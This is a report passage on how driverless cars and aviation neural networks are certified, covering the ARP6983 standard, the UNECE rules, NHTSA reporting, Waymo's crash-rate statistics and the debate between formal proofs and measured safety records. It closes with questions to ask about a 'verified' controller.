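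SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as its target publication date. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first version covers only levels C and D because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives June 2027 as the target date for a companion report on reinforcement learning.

The FAA is concerned that the draft puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished network. It wants applicants to set measurable requirements for the network's expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and the completeness of its data, and to show that the deployed system meets them. It has tried this approach on a low-risk function, agreeing with Collins Aerospace on how to certify at level D a small network that recommends cruising altitudes while the pilot makes every decision.

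#### UN and US rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), they must do so through a safety management system, a documented safety case, monitoring after release, and tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads.

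A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that the UN chose this approach over a single performance figure. The rules therefore require neither a fixed failure rate nor a proof. This gives manufacturers flexibility, but much depends on how critically each authority reads the argument. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning and cautions against treating them as final validation of the technology.

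In the United States, a standing order from NHTSA, the road safety regulator, requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, including minor ones. The order doesn't set a safety threshold the cars must meet, but the reports provide data for measuring crash rates. NHTSA can also open an investigation, as it did over the school buses.

### The safety record of a driverless fleet

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets, regardless of fault:

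| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 82% (77 to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.011 (0.002 to 0.032) | 95% (85 to 99%) |

The counts follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its rates, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

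The record is informative for all three outcomes in the table. The estimate for injuries of any kind has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study that found an 80 percent reduction after 7.1 million miles, about a fortieth of the current total.

Results for single cities are less conclusive. Waymo lists a 100 percent reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would still have a 15 percent chance of having none.

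The data also cannot show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. At the 2013 American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths over 271 million miles. Waymo says it has too few miles for a meaningful comparison, and it does not report deaths as a separate category. Its evidence on fatal crashes comes partly from simulation. In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided all of them when it drove the car that started the crash and 82 percent when it drove the other car.

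The choice of human benchmark affects the result. Waymo adjusts its estimate of the human injury-crash rate upward because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the 82 percent reduction would be about 74 percent. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it does not show how the cars compare with a sober, attentive driver. Raw crash reports also need cleaning. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, discarded about a quarter of the crashes that driverless operators had reported, including some where the automation was switched off or no real crash occurred, according to Carrier Management (2026).

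The comparison covers city streets, with no freeways and little snow, and it pools many versions of the software. If a new version drove 20 million miles without a serious crash, that would show, at 95 percent confidence, only that its serious-crash rate is below 0.15 per million miles, which is not far under the human rate of 0.21. Anyone who applies the older record to the new version has to argue that the update did not make the car worse.

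### Are proofs necessary?

People who want proofs for high-stakes systems point out that testing cannot show a one-in-a-billion failure rate before release. They can also cite networks that looked excellent until someone searched them systematically for failures, such as the second car-following network of Prebet and colleagues and the superhuman Go programs. Proofs also suit software that changes often, because a verifier that takes three seconds can check every update, while a test fleet has to drive its millions of miles again.

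Supporters of proofs also object on ethical grounds to making passengers and other road users part of the test.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety functions in aviation. A proof alone would probably not satisfy the association, because a verifier can prove a bound on a network without explaining how the network produces its outputs.

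Those who prefer measured rates reply that real accidents often begin outside the model used in a proof. A proof about braking distances would not have revealed that robotaxis drive past stopped school buses. Measured rates include such mistakes even if no one anticipated them. On this view, the word "verified" can do harm, because buyers and regulators may read a theorem about a simplified model as a statement about the car.

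They also argue that waiting causes harm. Waymo cites a RAND study which concluded that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Human drivers have no proof of safety either. No tool in 2026 can verify a complete camera-based driving system, so requiring such a proof would amount to a ban.

One way to limit the danger is to start with a few cars and gradually add more as they build a good record. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes the argument by Bishop and others for this "confidence bootstrapping". They consider it inevitable, because any claim of safety made before release has a real chance of being wrong, and they offer a statistical method for limiting the risk at each stage. Gradual expansion works less well where one early failure could kill hundreds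 of people.

The two sides disagree much less when they discuss the same system. For the small collision-avoidance network, a proof is stronger evidence because the physics is simple and nobody can measure precisely enough how often each kind of encounter really occurs. For city driving, the injury record of Waymo's fleet is stronger evidence than any existing proof because it reflects how the whole car performs on real streets.

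A large network is hard to judge before it first drives on public roads or after a major update, when it has neither a proof nor a record of its own. Waymo uses a safety case, completed before the cars go out, to decide whether a release is safe enough, and uses crash statistics only as a later check. Partial proofs are useful before release, provided the safety case states which hazards they cover.

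### Questions to ask about a "verified" controller

The cruise controller in the 2026 competition is verified, but only for 5 seconds of mild braking from a narrow range of starts. These questions bring out such limits:

- Does the guarantee cover every run in a set or a share of runs? If it is a share, what are τ and the confidence?
- Which conditions are in the covered set or the operating distribution, in numbers and units?
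- Did the engineers analyse the whole closed loop or only the network, and over what length of time?
- What does the cost measure, and what harm could a run cause while still meeting the threshold?
- How did they compare the equations or the simulator with the real system, and how large was the difference?
- Does the product run exactly the network they analysed, on the same hardware and in the same number format?
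- How many other versions did they try, and how many earlier tests did the controller fail?
- Has anyone with a reason to find failures searched for them since the last change?
- How many failures would the guarantee allow over the life of the whole fleet?
- How will the system detect that it has left the verified conditions, and can it still reach a safe state from there?
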